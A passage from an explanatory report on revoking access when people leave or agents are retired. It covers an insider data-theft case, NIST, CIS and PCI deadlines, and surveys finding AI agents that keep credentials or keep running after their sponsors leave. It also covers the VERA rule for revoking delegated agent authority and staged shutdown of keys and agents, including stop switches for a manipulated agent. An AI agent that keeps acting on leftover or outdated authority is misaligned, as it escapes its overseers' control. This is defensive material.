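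Some of his later actions did not depend on the company's accounts. The files he copied at 6:22 p.m. were on a laptop he had, so ending his network access would not have protected them. The company would have had to lock the laptop remotely. He also allegedly tried to get into a Department of Homeland Security laptop two days later, and drove to Texas on 24 February with an identity card from a government agency. A contract for someone who works with customers' systems should therefore list the devices and cards the customers provided and name who will tell the customers to cancel them.

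Prosecutors also allege that Muneeb took about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and used them to log in to other people's email, airline and bank accounts, in some cases as late as December 2025. Removing access doesn't recover data that someone has already copied. If a departing person could read customers' passwords, the only remedy is to have the customers change them, which is a further reason never to store passwords in readable form.

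### Deadlines in NIST, CIS and payment-card rules

Three widely used sets of rules cover departures. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, applies to US federal systems, and many other organisations use it voluntarily. The CIS Controls come from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, applies to systems that handle card data or affect its security.

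| Rules | When employment ends | When an account is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, revision 5 | Disable access within a period the organisation sets | Disable it after a period the organisation sets |
| CIS Controls, version 8.1 | Disable accounts immediately | Disable or delete it after 45 days |
| PCI DSS, version 4.0.1 | Revoke access immediately | Remove or disable it within 90 days |

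NIST's version covers more of the removal than the others, but it sets no fixed deadline. It requires the organisation to revoke the person's credentials as well as disable their access, and a separate control requires it to disable the accounts of people who pose a significant risk. The organisation chooses the time limit in both cases, and one that chose 30 days would comply but gain very little. CIS also requires immediate action after a change of role, and notes that disabling an account may be better than deleting it because deletion can destroy the audit trail.

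"Immediately" is stricter, but neither CIS nor the card industry defines it in minutes or says when the time starts, which could be when the manager speaks or when the personnel department files a form. The company has to define both in its own contract. Its five-minute deadline would be a reasonable reading of "immediately" for a planned departure, but the Akhter case suggests that even five minutes is too long for a dismissal.

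Limits on inactive accounts are a fallback for departures that nobody reported, but they don't catch accounts still in use. A thief who signs in once a month never reaches 45 days of inactivity, and neither does an agent that runs every night for a project that has ended. The rules on departures also cover people, not agents, so an agent's end date, review date or owner has to trigger the removal.

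### A survey of agents that keep their access

Delinea (2026), which sells identity security products, published a survey in September on how organisations control AI tools and agents. It questioned 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations with at least 500 employees that already use AI. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of the IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's or agent's access when a session ended. Some organisations revoke permissions on a schedule, some leave credentials active until an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tools.

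The survey also found that some organisations can revoke an agent's credentials at once but need more time to end its session. In half of cases, according to Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles*, the organisation lets the agent act with the rights of whoever launched it. Such an agent has no access of its own to remove, and its work may stop without warning when that person leaves.

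Delinea has a commercial interest in these findings, since its announcement recommends the kind of continuous authorisation that it sells. The 42% figure does not measure how many organisations have agents with leftover access, because some of those organisations may carefully remove access by hand, while an automatic process at one of the other 58% may end a session but miss a key. Respondents described their own organisations, and the sample excludes small companies like the invoicing company, which probably have less automation.

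Other vendors' figures support the same conclusion but don't establish the size of the problem. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), 26% of companies revoked a rogue agent's access within minutes, and 55% could revoke an agent's access within hours after a breach. A second survey by Delinea (2026), of 1,000 senior finance leaders in the United States and Britain, found that a "sizable share" of those using AI had agents that kept operating after the person who deployed them had left. The announcement gives no percentage for this, but it reports that only 22% had a single named owner for each application in one system of record. Without such a record, these agents would be hard to notice.

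### Agents with more than one sponsor

Removing an agent's access is harder when several people or agents have delegated work to it. Suppose two chains of delegation lead to the invoicing company's history agent, which checks past payments:

- Support worker → support agent → history agent
- Engineer → incident agent → history agent

The history agent in turn delegates some checks to an agent at an outside accounting firm. The company then withdraws the support agent's delegation to the history agent. If it also cancels every later delegation in that chain, the incident agent loses a helper it is still entitled to use.

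Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a precise rule for such cases. (The name stands for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, an "edge" being one delegation between two parties.) They treat the delegations as a graph G, with trusted starting points such as the support worker and the engineer. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of valid delegations connects it to a starting point. If someone withdraws delegation e:

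agents that lose authority = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of everyone connected to a starting point. In the example, the history agent is still connected through the incident agent, so nobody loses authority. The paper compares this rule with two common shortcuts. A cascade revokes the agent at the end of the withdrawn delegation and everything below it. A local cascade does the same but covers only agents that the company administers.

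| Delegation withdrawn | VERA's rule revokes | A cascade revokes | A local cascade revokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent to history agent | Nobody | History agent and accounting agent | History agent |
| Both delegations to the history agent | History agent and accounting agent | History agent and accounting agent | History agent only |

The full cascade is too broad in the first case, and the local one is too narrow in the second because it leaves the outside firm's agent with access. In the second case, withdrawing either delegation alone affects nobody, so a system that calculates the two withdrawals separately and combines the results would revoke nobody's access. It has to remove both delegations from the graph before calculating who loses access. When Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of simultaneous withdrawals on random graphs, combining separate results missed at least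 one agent in about 21% of them.

The accounting firm may not want to rely on the company's word about which agents have lost authority, so VERA supplies signed evidence. For each agent that keeps its authority, the evidence includes one complete chain of valid delegations. It also includes a full list of the delegations accepted by each agent that loses authority, signed by that agent's own operator. Without the full list, someone could cut off a working agent by leaving its other sponsor out of the evidence. The firm also checks that every agent on a signed roster is in one of the two groups.

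The researchers tested this on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In all 320 withdrawals where the agent had another sponsor, VERA's rule preserved the agent and the cascade revoked it. Over 1,960 withdrawals, the cascade gave exactly the right answer in 35.7% of cases and the local cascade in 49%. The test used VERA's rule to define the right answer, so VERA's perfect score shows only that the program follows the rule. The other scores show how far the shortcuts depart from it. The researchers created the workflows themselves, so the percentages are not estimates for real companies.

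The rule is right only if the sponsors meant that any one of them is enough to authorize the history agent. If the company requires both the support worker and the engineer to vouch for the agent, the agent should lose its authority when either withdraws. The company also has to apply the rule to each permission separately. If the incident agent had delegated only permission to read server logs, the history agent should lose its access to invoices when the support agent's delegation ends.

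The history agent should not finish the support worker's task, even if it has a second sponsor for the same permission. It may read invoices for the incident agent, but any token that names the support worker must be revoked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that authority tied to a particular chain needs a different rule. The company would therefore use VERA to decide whether the history agent stays active, and revoke the old chain's tokens separately.

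VERA also does not deliver the news of a withdrawal. Until the news arrives, a service may keep accepting the agent's requests. The paper suggests a budget for this:

requests on outdated authority = rate × (time the service relies on its last check + delivery delay)

If an agent sends two requests a second, the service relies on each access check for 300 seconds, and news of a withdrawal takes 10 seconds to arrive, the agent could make 2 × (300 + 10) = 620 requests after its access is withdrawn. For refunds, the invoicing company would want a new check for each request.

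With three agents and a few helpers, the company could manage without VERA. It could cancel all the history agent's tokens and let each remaining sponsor delegate again, which would interrupt the incident agent for perhaps a few seconds. VERA becomes more useful when dozens of agents at several companies depend on one another and nobody can see the whole graph.

### Shutting down without breaking the service

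Removing access quickly can also disrupt services. Suppose the contractor once put their personal token in the script that sends new invoice templates to production, and nobody replaced it. When the company revokes the token at 17:06, customers' invoices go out blank. Stopping an agent halfway through a release could leave some servers on the new version and others on the old one. After a failure like this, staff may put off the next removal, and leftover keys accumulate.

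The company can avoid most of this by separating people from services. If every script and scheduled job has its own identity, disabling a person's account breaks nothing, and the company can do it at once. Only the service identities then need a gradual shutdown. For an old API key, the engineer could proceed like this:

1. Look through the access logs for every program that uses the key. The logs should go back at least 35 days, since the script that produces the monthly accounts runs only once a month.
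2. Give each program its own new key while the old one still works.
3. Wait until the logs show no more use of the old key.
4. Disable the old key for ten minutes during working hours, then for a day. Engineers call this a scream test, because anyone who still depends on the key will complain.
5. Delete the key after another 35 days without complaints.

The overlap in the second and third steps gives a thief more time to use the old key. The engineer can reduce that danger by accepting the old key only from machines known to use it. If someone may already have stolen the key, or a dismissed employee could have copied it, the company should replace it immediately, even if that breaks a script. In the Akhter case, an hour without some of the databases would have done far less harm than losing them.

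In a planned shutdown of the deployment agent, the release system first stops sending it new tasks, and the agent has 15 minutes to finish the current release or return the servers to the previous version. If it does neither, the engineer takes over. The company then blocks new sub-agents, stops the existing ones, and removes the agent's identity, tokens and keys. The stop switches are for a manipulated agent, which should get no grace period.

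If the company retires the support agent after it has sent a refund request but before the payment processor has replied, the refund stays in the queue, marked as unfinished. Zhou and Zhang warn that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown, so a successor that works through the queue might pay the customer twice. Before the handover, the support worker should compare each unfinished refund with the processor's records and remove from the queue any that have already gone through. The new agent then needs its own token and a fresh approval for any refund above its limit, because the old approvals named the old agent.
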